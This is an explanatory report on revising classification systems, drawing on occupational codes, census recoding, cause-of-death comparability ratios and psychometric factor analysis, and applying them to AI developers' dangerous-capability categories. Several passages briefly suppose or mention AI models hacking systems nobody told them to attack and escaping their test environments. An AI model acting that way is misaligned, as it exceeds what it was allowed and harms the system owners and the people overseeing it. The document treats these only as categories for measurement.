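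In 2010 a panel of the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, reviewed O*NET in *A Database for a Changing Economy*. The panel considered the database valuable but wanted more research into the quality of its ratings. It recommended two outside advisory boards, one for technical questions and one for users. It also urged the Department of Labor to concentrate on the core database and leave most new tools to others.

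The panel also considered whether the Social Security Administration could use O*NET to decide disability claims. The agency needed more precise information on the physical demands of work than O*NET provided, and the panel recommended that the agency and the Department of Labor study whether O*NET could be modified. The agency eventually turned to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which now runs a separate Occupational Requirements Survey that measures physical demands, working conditions and mental demands for detailed SOC occupations. This gave the agency a suitable measure without a new classification of jobs, and the results can be compared with other figures for the same occupations.

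### A slow list with a faster one beneath it

The SOC changes slowly so that employment and wage figures stay comparable for years. O*NET can add an occupation between SOC revisions without affecting those figures, because each O*NET occupation still belongs to one SOC code. OMB recommends O*NET's structure to anyone who needs more detail than the SOC offers.

The lower layer can also include occupations that fail the SOC's data requirement, because it only has to describe occupations, not count the people in them. In 2016, for example, 62 submissions requested a separate SOC occupation for clinical nurse specialists. The committee refused, partly because their work resembled that of registered nurses and partly because data was difficult to collect. O*NET lists them separately, under registered nurses. It also lists sustainability specialists, although the committee had dropped closely related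 occupations from the SOC.

Some occupations appear in the lower layer first. O*NET had an entry for software quality assurance engineers and testers before the SOC gave them their own code in 2018. While an occupation is in the lower layer, statisticians can see whether it lasts and whether employers agree on what it involves.

The department can add a title to the faster layer quickly, but collecting good data on it takes longer. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, each annual O*NET release assigned or reassigned about 100 occupations to levels of preparation, using new survey data. At that rate, a full pass through 923 occupations would take about nine years. O*NET also has to renumber its occupations whenever the SOC categories above them change, and users then need a crosswalk to connect the old codes to the new.

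The four risks in the EU's code of practice change slowly, while AI developers revise their own categories every few months, and there is no fixed connection between the two. O*NET's codes show which SOC occupation each entry belongs to, but no rule requires an AI developer to publish which of the EU's risks each of its categories falls under, or to keep reporting at the broader level after it changes the narrower categories.

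### Keeping other uses out of the design

OMB designs the SOC only for statistics, without considering the needs of bodies that use it for regulation, tax or administration. The committee applied this rule when it refused several requests for changes to help with immigration and wage decisions. Before an agency uses the SOC in a non-statistical programme, its head must determine that the definitions suit the programme's objectives, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

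The rule came under the most pressure over emergency dispatchers. In 2016 the committee received 4,466 submissions on their classification. The commenters wanted a new title, "Public Safety Telecommunicators", and a move from office support to protective services, alongside police and firefighters. Many also wanted the importance of the work recognized. Under its rules, the committee ignores both the number of comments and the perceived importance of an occupation.

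The committee looked at job postings and position descriptions instead. It found that 93% used "dispatcher" or a similar term, and only 4% used "telecommunicator". It also found that the most common tasks were taking calls and entering information, which resembled office work more than protective work. It refused to change the title or move the occupation, and added that a move would break comparisons over time.

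OMB accepted all of the committee's final recommendations except this one. It changed the title, saying the new one better reflected the full scope of the work, but left the occupation in office support instead of reclassifying it as the campaign had wanted. Because the code and group stayed the same, the new title did little harm to the statistics.

Congress has since raised the issue with OMB, and OMB asked the committee to look at it again for 2028. APCO International (2024), an association of public-safety communications officials, has again asked for the move to protective services. Interested parties therefore still request changes despite the rule, but the committee has a published reason to refuse them, and any exception is easy to see.

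AI developers can't simply adopt the same rule, because they create dangerous capability categories in order to decide on safeguards. They could still separate measurement from decisions by using one document to define what a category covers and how to test it, and another to set out what the company must do at each level. A company that wanted to relax its response could then change only the second document. That would avoid the confusion Anthropic caused by changing its AI research threshold and its promised response together.

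### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Occupational classifications put each worker in one category, so statisticians can count a broad occupation by adding up the narrower ones within it. If a taxonomy of AI capabilities gave each skill only one place, it would hide some dangers, because the same skill in finding software flaws could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers or help a model escape its test environment. A broad AI category may also need its own test, since a model that is below the thresholds for both finding flaws and staying hidden could still be dangerous if it can do both fairly well.

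If the Census Bureau can't measure an occupation, it still counts the workers in a residual category, so the total is still right. But if a developer leaves a dangerous capability off its list because it can't measure it, the danger may not appear anywhere. The SOC's data requirement is therefore sensible for jobs but risky as a condition for adding an AI category. OpenAI's measurability criterion has some of the same risk.

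Jobs also change slowly. A statistical agency can spend more than four years on a revision because most occupations change little in that time. In less time, AI developers went from publishing their first frameworks to reporting a model at the top of OpenAI's cyber scale. Even O*NET's pace would be too slow for tests of AI. The SOC's timetable is less useful than its procedures, which include giving changed categories new codes, publishing reasons for decisions, releasing a draft for comment and keeping a broader level stable above the detailed one.

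The largest difference is who decides. Dispatchers' and nurses' associations campaign to change how the government classifies their members, but they can't make the changes themselves. The committee has representatives from 18 federal agencies and components, and if OMB overrules it, OMB has to do so in public. An AI company usually proposes a category, defines it, runs the tests and reports the results, which may delay its own product. Written rules would help outsiders notice when a company departed from them, but would not give anyone else the power to refuse the change.

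## Measuring what a reclassification does to a time series

A crosswalk maps old categories to new ones, which is all a user needs if statisticians only renamed an occupation or merged two. If they split an occupation or moved some of its workers elsewhere, the crosswalk lists the possible destinations but may not give the share of workers who went to each. Without those shares, nobody can tell how much of a rise or fall in an occupation's numbers comes from the reclassification.

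The US Census Bureau revised its occupation codes heavily between the 1970 and 1980 censuses. *Proposed Category System for 1960-2000 Census Occupations* (Meyer and Osborne, 2005) reports how this affected retail sales workers other than clerks, who had a single code in 1970. Under the 1980 codes they fell into seven categories, including sellers of motor vehicles and boats (37%), furniture (20%) and building supplies (16%). An analyst who moved them all to the largest category would misclassify 63% of them. The same method would misclassify only 14% of accountants, because the rest stayed in the category for accountants and auditors.

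To get these percentages, statisticians have to sort the same people under both systems, a method known as double classification.

### A worked example

The method has five steps:

1. Take a set of cases that already have an old category, along with their original descriptions.
2. Assign each case to a new category by reading the description, without looking at the old label.
3. Count the cases in each combination of old and new category.
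4. Divide each count by the total for its old category to get the conversion shares.
5. Divide each new category's total by the total for the matching old category to get the comparability ratio.

Suppose an AI developer has 100 incident reports, 60 under "cyber" and 40 under "autonomy". It adds a third category, "model-led attacks", for cases in which a model hacks a system that nobody told it to attack. After rereading all the reports, it gets these counts:

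| | New cyber | New model-led attacks | New autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cyber | 42 | 15 | 3 | 60 |
| Old autonomy | 3 | 9 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 24 | 31 | 100 |

Of the old cyber cases, 70% stay in cyber, 25% become model-led attacks and 5% move to autonomy. Of the old autonomy cases, 70% stay in autonomy, 22.5% become model-led attacks and 7.5% move to cyber. The comparability ratio is 45 / 60 = 0.75 for cyber and 31 / 40 = 0.775 for autonomy. Model-led attacks have no ratio because no old category matches them.

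The developer can now convert figures from an earlier year for which it kept only the totals, say 80 cyber incidents and 20 autonomy incidents:

new cyber = (0.70 × 80) + (0.075 × 20) = 57.5

If it then records 50 cyber incidents in the first year of the new system, the published count falls by 38%, from 80 to 50, but the comparable count falls by only 13%, from 57.5 to 50.

Multiplying 80 by the comparability ratio would give 60 instead of 57.5. The ratio is less accurate here because it ignores how many autonomy cases there were in the earlier year. It also shows only the net effect of the change. In the table, 18 cases leave cyber and 3 arrive. If 18 had arrived, the ratio would be 1, even though almost a third of the category's cases had been replaced.

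### Separating reclassification from mistakes

People who classify cases make mistakes, and in a table like this one a mistake looks the same as a real move between categories. In 1988 the US General Social Survey coded the jobs of its respondents and their spouses and fathers under both the 1970 and 1980 census systems, using different coders for each. Smith, Crovitz and Walsh (1988), in *Measuring Occupation*, compared the results with the Census Bureau's tables of possible matches. For example, a plumber under the 1970 system could have any of four 1980 codes, so any other 1980 code suggested an error. Typical errors included confusing chemists with pharmacists, and locomotive engineers with mechanical engineers. After recoding the suspicious cases, Smith and colleagues accepted only nine pairings that were missing from the Bureau's tables.

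This check can't catch a wrong code that forms a permitted pair. *Industry and Occupation Imputation* (Weidman 1989) describes a further precaution the Census Bureau took with its own sample of 1970 records. Coders classified the sample a second time under the 1970 system and resolved any differences, so each record had an original 1970 code, a corrected one and a 1980 code. Analysts could then see which apparent moves came from errors in the original coding.

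### From 127,125 records to 1.7 million

The Census Bureau's sample contained 127,125 records, drawn at random from the long questionnaires of the 1970 census. In this sample, 118 of the 1970 occupations each corresponded to a single 1980 occupation, and more than 300 corresponded to several. Researchers wanted 1980 codes for about 1.7 million other records in the public 1970 files, but classifying them by hand would have cost too much.

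Clogg, Rubin and colleagues (1991), in *Multiple Imputation of Industry and Occupation Codes in Census Public-Use Samples*, describe how they predicted the codes instead. They used multiple imputation, which fills in each missing value several times so that the differences among the guesses show how uncertain they are. It took hundreds of logistic regressions, each of which estimated a probability of the form

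p = 1 / (1 + e^(−xβ))

where x describes a person's characteristics, such as sex, age, education and hours worked, and β contains the weights that the regression learned from the double-coded sample.

The team coded industries in the same way, and Weidman uses libraries as an example. The sample had 202 records with the 1970 code for libraries, of which 189 went to one 1980 industry and 8, 3 and 2 went to three others. The first regression estimated a person's chance of belonging to the largest of the four industries. The second separated the next largest from the remaining two, and the third separated those two from each other. A computer then used the probabilities to draw a code at random for each record. It did this five times, with a different plausible set of weights each time.

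The industry models sorted people into 2,304 combinations of characteristics, but some models for small categories were fitted to only four records. Standard methods often can't produce an estimate from so little data. The team therefore added a small amount of artificial data to every combination, which pulled uncertain estimates towards the overall shares. A developer with a few dozen incidents would also have too little data.

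A simpler method applies the same conversion shares to everyone. Beard, Verdeja and colleagues, in *Crosswalks to convert U.S. Census Bureau industry and occupation codes, 1980-2018*, illustrate it with child care workers, whose 1980 category split into three in 1990, with shares of 0.3368, 0.3334 and 0.3298. The user draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each worker. A number up to 0.3368 puts the worker in the first new category, one between 0.3368 and 0.6702 in the second, and a higher one in the third.

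Beard and colleagues note that individual workers may get the wrong code, but that the proportions will be right across the whole dataset. That holds only if the dataset resembles the population that supplied the shares. In a dataset containing only people who run family day care, one of the three new categories, about two-thirds would get the wrong code. The regressions reduce this problem by taking each person's characteristics into account.

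### What harmonised categories lose

Meyer and Osborne gave up detail instead of predicting it. They built a harmonised list of 389 occupation categories for the censuses from 1960 to 2000, mainly by merging the 504 categories in the 1990 census. This gives users a long series without any random assignment. To find mistakes, they checked for sudden jumps in an occupation's average earnings, spread of earnings or share of the workforce, because a jump probably meant that the occupation's definition had changed.

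A harmonised list can show only distinctions that the census made throughout the period. The 1960 and 1970 censuses counted chiropractors and midwives separately, but later ones didn't, so the harmonised list puts both in "other health and therapy". It puts the retail sales workers of 1970 in a broad category for salespeople "not elsewhere classified". Some categories also have no data for some years. The 1960 census had one code for statisticians and actuaries, and Meyer and Osborne assigned all of them to statisticians, the larger group, which left no figure for actuaries that year. In all, 295 of the 1,945 combinations of category and census year (about 15%) were empty.

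The choice of base year also affects which categories a time series can distinguish. An older harmonised list of occupations, which the IPUMS data project at the University of Minnesota based on the 1950 census, goes back to 1850 but does not separate computer programmers from electrical engineers or mathematical scientists. A time series of AI incidents that used only the categories of 2023 would similarly hide new dangers.

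*Updated unified category system for 1960-2000 Census occupations* (Meyer, 2010) uses prediction to try to recover some of the lost detail. Actuaries usually worked in insurance and earned more than statisticians. Meyer used these and other clues from later censuses to identify 30 likely actuaries among 199 people in a 1960 sample. In a test on later data, the method was right 88% of the time.

The method did less well for some other occupations. Meyer correctly assigned 73% of personnel workers to either managers or specialists, but putting them all in the larger group would have been right for 78%. The advantage of prediction in that case is that it leaves neither group empty. Prediction also risks circular reasoning, which Meyer acknowledges but doesn't consider serious. If the method partly uses high pay to identify actuaries in 1960, a researcher can't safely use the result to show that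 actuaries were well paid.

### The same deaths under two classifications

In 1999, the United States began classifying deaths under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which has about 8,000 categories, compared with about 5,000 in the ninth. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues measured the effect on death statistics in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (2001). They took deaths from 1996 that already had a cause under the ninth revision and classified them again under the tenth, mostly by computer. Their preliminary results covered 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%. The software could not process most of the others.

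A ratio above 1 in the table means that the tenth revision assigns more of the same deaths to that cause.

| Cause of death | Comparability ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Includes "Alzheimer's-type dementia", which the ninth revision put under presenile dementia |
| Septicemia | 1.1949 | Takes priority over pneumonia when a certificate lists both |
| Kidney cancer | 1.0000 | Deaths moving in and out balanced exactly |
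| Heart disease | 0.9858 | Cardiac arrest no longer counts as the cause if the certificate gives a more specific one |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Pneumonia counts as a consequence of many more conditions |

Of the deaths in the study, 19,121 were classified as Alzheimer's disease under the ninth revision and 29,707 under the tenth. The reclassification alone would have moved Alzheimer's into the ten leading causes of death in 1996, at number eight. A ratio close to 1 can also correspond to a large shift. The ratio for heart disease is only 1.4% below 1, but that represents 8,841 deaths.

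Influenza and pneumonia show how misleading the raw figures can be. Recorded deaths fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, or by 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio gives

91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144

and the fall shrinks to 0.7%. Almost all of the apparent improvement came from the new classification.

The main reason for this was a change in the coding rules, not in the definition of pneumonia. A death certificate can list several conditions, and coders follow rules to choose one as the underlying cause. The tenth revision changed those rules so that coders would more often choose the disease that had led to the pneumonia. AI incidents also often fit more than one category, as the Hugging Face break-in did. If a developer changed its rule for choosing between cyber and misalignment, both series could jump even though neither definition had changed.

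Coding instructions can affect a ratio just as much. The ratio for motor vehicle accidents was at first 0.8527, because the tenth revision required a certificate to state that the vehicle had a motor. US officials then decided that a certificate only had to place the accident on a highway or road, and the ratio rose to 0.9754. A comparability ratio therefore applies only to a particular set of coding instructions, so a developer needs to publish its instructions with any ratio it reports.

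### Conversion shares drift

The main limit of the method is that conversion shares come from one period and become less accurate as the cases change. By 1998 the Alzheimer's ratio was already out of date. Doctors were reporting Alzheimer's-type dementia more often, so the group that the tenth revision would move into Alzheimer's disease was growing faster than the group already there:

| US deaths under the ninth revision | 1996 | 1998 |
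|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 21,397 | 22,725 |
| Presenile dementia | 11,877 | 15,672 |
| Approximate ratio if all presenile dementia moves to Alzheimer's | 1.56 | 1.69 |

Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. Applying the 1996 ratio to the 1998 figure gives about 35,300 deaths, while adding the two categories gives about 38,400. Anyone who used the older ratio would therefore mistake about 3,100 reclassified deaths for part of a rise in Alzheimer's between 1998 and 1999.

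Shares can also differ between groups within the same period. Anderson and colleagues advise caution when applying the national ratios to a particular age group, race, sex or state, because the mix of causes may differ from the national one. In AI, conversion shares from chatbot incidents might be wrong for agents that can run software, and shares from one developer might be wrong for another.

Frequent revisions make drift worse. Converting an occupation code from 1980 to 2018 with the crosswalks of Beard and colleagues takes five conversions, each with its own errors. A developer that revised its categories twice a year would need five conversions in two and a half years.

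One remedy is to use both classifications for a while. The Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, coded jobs under both the 1990 and 2000 census systems from 2000 to 2002. Meyer assembled 102,181 of these records from three successive Marches. With several years of overlap, analysts can check whether the share of each old category that goes to each new one is changing, instead of assuming it is constant.

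### What a double-classified AI set would need

Test tasks have an advantage over deaths and jobs because a developer can use the same ones for years. A developer that has kept results for each task can recalculate old models' scores exactly, without conversion shares.

Conversion shares can't replace missing task results, because the share of tasks that move to a category doesn't show how many of them the model can do. In the earlier example, a model passed 13 of 20 cyber tasks, and half the tasks went to each new category. Splitting the passes in half too gives each category 6.5, below the threshold of 7, although the model had passed nine of the flaw-finding tasks.

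If a new category requires tasks that older models never attempted, the developer has to run those models on the new tasks with similar tools and prompts. If the old and new tests share only some tasks, the developer also needs a way to link the scores. When experts decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, the same experts should judge the same model under both the old and new wordings of the threshold. Anthropic could have done this when it redefined its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

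Incidents are more like deaths, since new ones keep arriving and the mix changes. A useful double-classified set of incidents would need:

- **Full descriptions:** what the model did, who asked for it, what tools it had and every category that might apply, as well as the one finally chosen.
- **Fixed rules:** written definitions for both systems, with instructions for cases that fit two categories.
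- **Independent classifiers:** people who work without seeing each other's answers, including some from outside the company, with a record of how often they disagree.
- **A place for misfits:** a row and a column for incidents that only one of the two systems covers.
- **Repetition:** a fresh sample at each revision, and preferably a period in which the developer reports under both systems.

A large enough sample is harder to arrange. For the change from 1990 to 2000 codes, the Census Bureau double-coded at least 200 people from each old occupation, or everyone if there were fewer than 200. Few AI categories are likely to have that many well-documented incidents. In the worked example, 9 of 40 autonomy cases, or 22.5%, became model-led attacks. If those 40 were a random sample of a much larger number of incidents, the true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 35%. A developer should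 publish that range along with the share.

The frameworks and system cards of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to include a double-classified set of tasks or incidents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework relates the company's categories to those in the EU code, but this is closer to a crosswalk because it doesn't classify the same cases under both lists.

Secrecy is a weak reason for not publishing the results. Developers can't safely release detailed biological weapons tasks, but they could publish a table showing how many tasks moved from each old category to each new one, and the models' scores under both systems. If they did this before finalizing the new categories, they could also see which results would change.

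## What research on human abilities says about how fine categories should be

Double classification can show how much a split changes the figures, but not whether the split was worth making. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how finely to divide mental abilities, and most of their evidence comes from test scores. If people who do well on one test nearly always do well on another, putting the two in separate categories adds little.

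### How factor analysis works

The main method is factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. It starts from a table of correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores move in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Suppose a large group of people takes two verbal tests and two spatial ones, with these invented results:

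| | Vocabulary | Reading | Paper folding | Block rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Reading | 0.72 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Paper folding | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Block rotation | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so one general factor might explain them. Each test has a "loading", which here is its correlation with the factor. If the tests had nothing in common except the general factor, the correlation between any two of them would equal the product of their loadings. Try loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for reading, 0.6 for paper folding and 0.5 for block rotation:

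vocabulary and paper folding: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 (actual 0.48)

vocabulary and reading: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 (actual 0.72)

paper folding and block rotation: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 (actual 0.55)

The general factor explains all four correlations between a verbal test and a spatial one. But the correlation between the two verbal tests is 0.16 higher than the general factor can explain, and the correlation between the two spatial tests is 0.25 higher, so each pair must share something else. A verbal factor with a loading of 0.4 on both verbal tests would explain the first gap (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), and a spatial factor with a loading of 0.5 on both spatial tests would explain the second (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25).

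An analyst could also reproduce exactly the same table without the general factor, by assuming only a verbal and a spatial factor that correlate at about 0.65. Factor analysis can therefore show which tests belong together, but it may not be able to show whether a general ability underlies them all.

### One general ability or several

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that one general factor explained the correlations among his tests quite well, as long as each test also measured something specific to itself. Most of his tests resembled schoolwork. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to college students and found evidence for seven narrower abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

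Later researchers showed that the two findings were compatible, according to Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a review published by the OECD. They arranged the abilities in a hierarchy, so that a test score can depend on several levels at once:

score = general ability + group ability + ability specific to the test + error

In the invented table, the general factor explains 64% of the variation in vocabulary scores (0.8 squared) and the verbal factor explains another 16%. The remaining 20% is error or specific to the vocabulary test. Kyllonen reports that, across real tests, the general factor accounts for 30% to 70% of the variation between people.

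The number of factors an analyst finds also depends on who takes the tests and which tests they take. Thurstone tested college students, who probably differ less in general ability than the whole population does, and this would have made his seven abilities look more separate. Kyllonen quotes the psychologist Wendy Johnson's complaint that factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it". For example, no factor can appear for an ability that none of the tests measures.

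### Carroll's three levels

The most thorough attempt to get round the limits of individual studies was John Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993). Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets that researchers had collected over most of a century, and arranged the results in three levels, which he called strata:

| Level | Number of abilities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1 | General intelligence |
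| Broad | 8 | Fluid intelligence (reasoning), crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and language), visual perception, retrieval |
| Narrow | More than 70 | Induction and quantitative reasoning, both under fluid intelligence |

Carroll applied the same statistical procedure to every dataset, but he still had to decide whether factors from different studies were the same. For this he relied mainly on his informed but subjective judgement of what the tests contained.

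McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, quotes Carroll as saying that when scores on two tests don't correlate, the underlying processes are probably quite different. Carroll was much more cautious about inferring from a correlation that two tests involve the same process. Vocabulary and arithmetic scores could correlate, for example, just because good schools teach both well.

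A low correlation between two skills is therefore good evidence for putting them in separate categories. A high correlation is weaker evidence for merging them, because skills that have always improved together may stop doing so when the conditions that linked them change.

### How a broad ability came to be split

Carroll's hierarchy is now part of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll framework, or CHC, which also draws on the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn. According to McGrew, who worked with both Carroll and Horn, the test author Richard Woodcock arranged the shared name with them in 1999 so that the developers of two intelligence tests could refer to the theory behind both. Horn and Carroll never agreed about the general factor at the top of the hierarchy. Horn considered it a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, though he conceded that nobody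 had proved this. They could still share a framework because their lists of broad abilities were so similar.

*Giftedness*, a 2026 review, counts 16 broad abilities in an updated version of CHC, twice as many as Carroll had. One proposed addition is emotional intelligence, which psychologists had only begun to study when Carroll published his book. In a 2014 study that Kyllonen cites, people took ordinary cognitive tests along with two tests each of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. The study found a broad emotional factor.

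Another revision split CHC's broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which had covered both learning new material and quickly producing words or ideas from memory. These are now separate abilities, called learning efficiency and retrieval fluency. The split partly restores a distinction Carroll made. His eight broad abilities included one for memory and learning and another for retrieval.

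Jewsbury and Bowden (2017), in *Construct Validity of Fluency and Implications for the Factorial Structure of Memory*, reanalysed five datasets to test where fluency belonged. Fluency tests, such as naming as many words as possible that begin with a certain letter, were more closely related to processing speed and acquired knowledge than to the memory category that contained them. This is good evidence for removing fluency from that category, but where it should go is less clear, because they also found that it might form a broad ability of its own.

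*A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) adds evidence from network analysis, which doesn't assume any hidden factors. It links two tests if their scores still correlate after controlling for scores on all the other tests. McGrew and colleagues applied it to 20 measures from an intelligence test taken by 3,258 people aged 9 to 19, and found seven groups of measures that matched CHC's broad abilities, including a separate group for retrieval fluency.

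This supports the split only in part. The fluency group consisted of two measures that both ask people to list as many words of some kind as they can in a minute, so their scores might correlate because the tasks are so similar. McGrew and colleagues had left the measures of learning efficiency out of their main analysis, and the groups became less clear when those measures were put back. They concluded that learning efficiency needed further study with other tests. A reviser needs evidence for both new categories to justify a split, and the evidence for fluency is much better than the evidence for learning efficiency.

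### Whether CHC has too many broad abilities

Several critics, including Canivez and Youngstrom (2019), think CHC has too many abilities and too little evidence for them. Test publishers have a reason to provide a detailed profile of a child's strengths and weaknesses, because teachers and school psychologists like one. The critics argue that the general factor explains most of what these tests measure, and that what remains is too small and unreliable to interpret as a separate score for each broad ability.

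Critics also point out that the early support for CHC was circular, because McGrew and his colleagues used the theory to design the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence tests, then used data from those tests to support the theory. McGrew accepts the gist of this criticism for the framework's early years but says it no longer applies, because researchers have since confirmed the structure in other data. He cites a study of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported CHC's classification of 65 of 66 tests.

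The evidence on whether publishers of intelligence tests claim too many factors is mixed. Frazier and Youngstrom reported in 2007 that the number of factors publishers claimed had risen over time, and that the data increasingly failed to support them. In *Are Contemporary Intelligence Tests Overfactored?* (2017), McGill checked several popular tests against statistical rules for counting factors and concluded that this concern may have been overstated. However, these rules can miss smaller factors when there is a strong general factor.

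McGrew and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the critics' statistical method. In the critics' usual analysis, the general factor acts directly on every test, and the broad abilities account only for the correlations that remain. In the invented table, the verbal factor explains 16% of the variation in vocabulary scores when the analysis includes a general factor and 82% when it doesn't. The correlations are the same in both cases, so the smaller share doesn't prove that verbal ability is unimportant.

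McGrew and colleagues say the critics have claimed "a premature victory", and their point about method is sound. But their network study is weak evidence against the charge of circularity. They used a Woodcock-Johnson test and chose the 20 measures in advance to represent CHC's abilities, so it is not very surprising that they found those abilities.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Data from thousands of people can show that two abilities are distinct even if a short test can't reliably measure the difference in one person. The defenders have a good case that many of the broad abilities are distinct, but so do the critics who say many individual scores are too imprecise to report.

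### Fleishman's abilities and the description of jobs

O*NET describes what jobs require with a list of abilities that comes from the work of Edwin Fleishman, who published a taxonomy of psychomotor abilities, such as coordinating several limbs, in 1954 and later helped extend the approach to other human abilities. O*NET has 52 abilities in four groups:

- **Cognitive:** for example, oral comprehension, deductive reasoning and number facility.
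- **Psychomotor:** control of movement, including reaction time.
- **Physical:** what the body can do, such as lifting or keeping up an effort.
- **Sensory and perceptual:** for example, auditory attention and speech recognition.

Eight occupational analysts rate how important each ability is to an occupation and what level the work requires. Kyllonen considers the cognitive part of the list largely consistent with CHC. The full list is much wider than Carroll's, though, because he deliberately left out physical and psychomotor abilities. A classification of jobs has to include them, since a roofer needs balance and a surgeon needs steady hands.

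A list of abilities for describing jobs can also usefully separate abilities that people tend to have together. Someone who is good at mathematical reasoning is usually good at quick arithmetic too, so a psychologist might combine the two into one score. But a job can require one far more than the other. A market trader, for example, adds up prices all day but rarely sets up an equation.

The same applies to dangerous capabilities. A developer might need separate categories for finding software flaws and staying hidden in a network, even if nearly all models that are good at the first are also good at the second, because the two skills call for different safeguards. Correlations between scores show whether two categories are redundant as measurements, but not whether developers need both to make decisions.

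Finer categories require more ratings. When Kyllonen wrote, O*NET covered more than 950 occupations, and eight analysts each gave two ratings per occupation for every ability. Adding one ability would therefore have required about 15,000 new ratings. Kyllonen notes that O*NET had no ratings for emotional intelligence or the ability to collaborate, though it could add them.

### Broad and narrow predictors of job performance

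Employers who test applicants have to decide whether to measure general ability or the particular abilities that a job seems to need. The evidence for measuring general ability is strong. Even McGrew and colleagues, who defend narrower scores, accept that the general factor is the best single predictor of a wide variety of outcomes. Researchers disagree about how much specific abilities add to its predictions.

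Suppose that general ability correlates at 0.50 with performance in a job, spatial ability correlates at 0.40, and the two abilities correlate with each other at 0.70. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that an ability explains, and a regression gives the share for both together:

general ability alone: 25%

spatial ability alone: 16%

both together: 25.5%

An employer who already tests general ability gains almost nothing from adding a spatial test, because the share of variance explained rises by only half a percentage point. This is the practical case for broad measures, but it does not show that spatial ability is irrelevant to the job. Of the 25.5% that the two tests explain together, general ability alone accounts for 9.5 points, spatial ability alone for 0.5, and the remaining 15.5 are common to both. Analysts who enter general ability into the regression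 first credit it with all of the common part. There is little reason to do that if general ability is only a summary of many specific skills, as Horn believed.

The answer also depends on the job. For a technical draughtsman, the two correlations might be reversed, at 0.50 for spatial ability and 0.40 for general ability. The spatial test would then explain 25% by itself, and the general test would add only half a percentage point. A broad predictor is likely to work better for an overall rating of someone's work, which mixes many tasks, while a narrow predictor is more likely to work better for a measure of one task.

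Research on schoolchildren shows a similar pattern. McGrew and colleagues cite many studies in which some broad abilities predicted reading, writing or mathematics even after allowing for general ability, and the abilities that helped differed between school subjects. Their critics used the other kind of statistical analysis and found that the broad abilities added little. As with employment, the result depends partly on whether researchers credit general ability or the broad abilities with the predictive power they share.

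*Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* (2023) considers another way specific abilities might matter. A person's "tilt" is the difference between two of their abilities, such as verbal and mathematical. Two applicants with equal general ability can have opposite tilts, which an overall score would not show.

For dangerous capabilities, the outcome to predict is usually narrow, such as whether a novice can complete a particular laboratory procedure with a model's help. A measure of general capability might predict this well for most models but fail for one trained heavily on biology.

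### Haberman's test of a subscore

Even if a narrow category is real and useful, a test may not have enough questions to measure it. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) gives a way to check this for subscores, which are scores on one part of a test, such as the mathematics questions in a general exam. A person's true subscore is the average they would get over many equivalent versions of that part. Under Haberman's rule, a subscore is worth reporting only if it estimates the true subscore better than the total score does.

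The comparison uses a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that an estimate is no better than assuming everyone has the average subscore, and 1 means that it is perfect. The two accuracies are:

accuracy of the subscore = reliability of the subscore

accuracy of the total = (correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

Reliability is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of the test. Take a subscore with a reliability of 0.60 and a total with a reliability of 0.92:

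| Correlation between true scores | Accuracy of the subscore | Accuracy of the total | Better estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 × 0.92 = 0.75 | Total |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 × 0.92 = 0.33 | Subscore |

The two are equally accurate when the correlation is about 0.81, the square root of 0.60 / 0.92. A total score can estimate mathematical ability better than the mathematics score does because it comes from many more questions, so luck affects it less. If the two true scores are nearly the same, this advantage outweighs the fact that the total measures something slightly different.

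A longer subtest can change the result. By a standard formula, doubling the number of questions raises a reliability of 0.60 to 2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75, which matches the figure for the total in the first row. If a narrow category fails Haberman's test, the remedy may therefore be to add questions instead of merging the category with another.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, applied the rule to an exam for future primary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

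| Subject | Accuracy of the subscore | Accuracy of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only mathematics passed, which was not unusual. Sinharay surveyed 25 exams and found that 16 had no subscore worth reporting, although several of them reported subscores anyway. His simulations suggested that a subscore is worth reporting only if it is based on at least roughly 20 questions and its true score correlates at less than about 0.85 with the true scores of the other parts.

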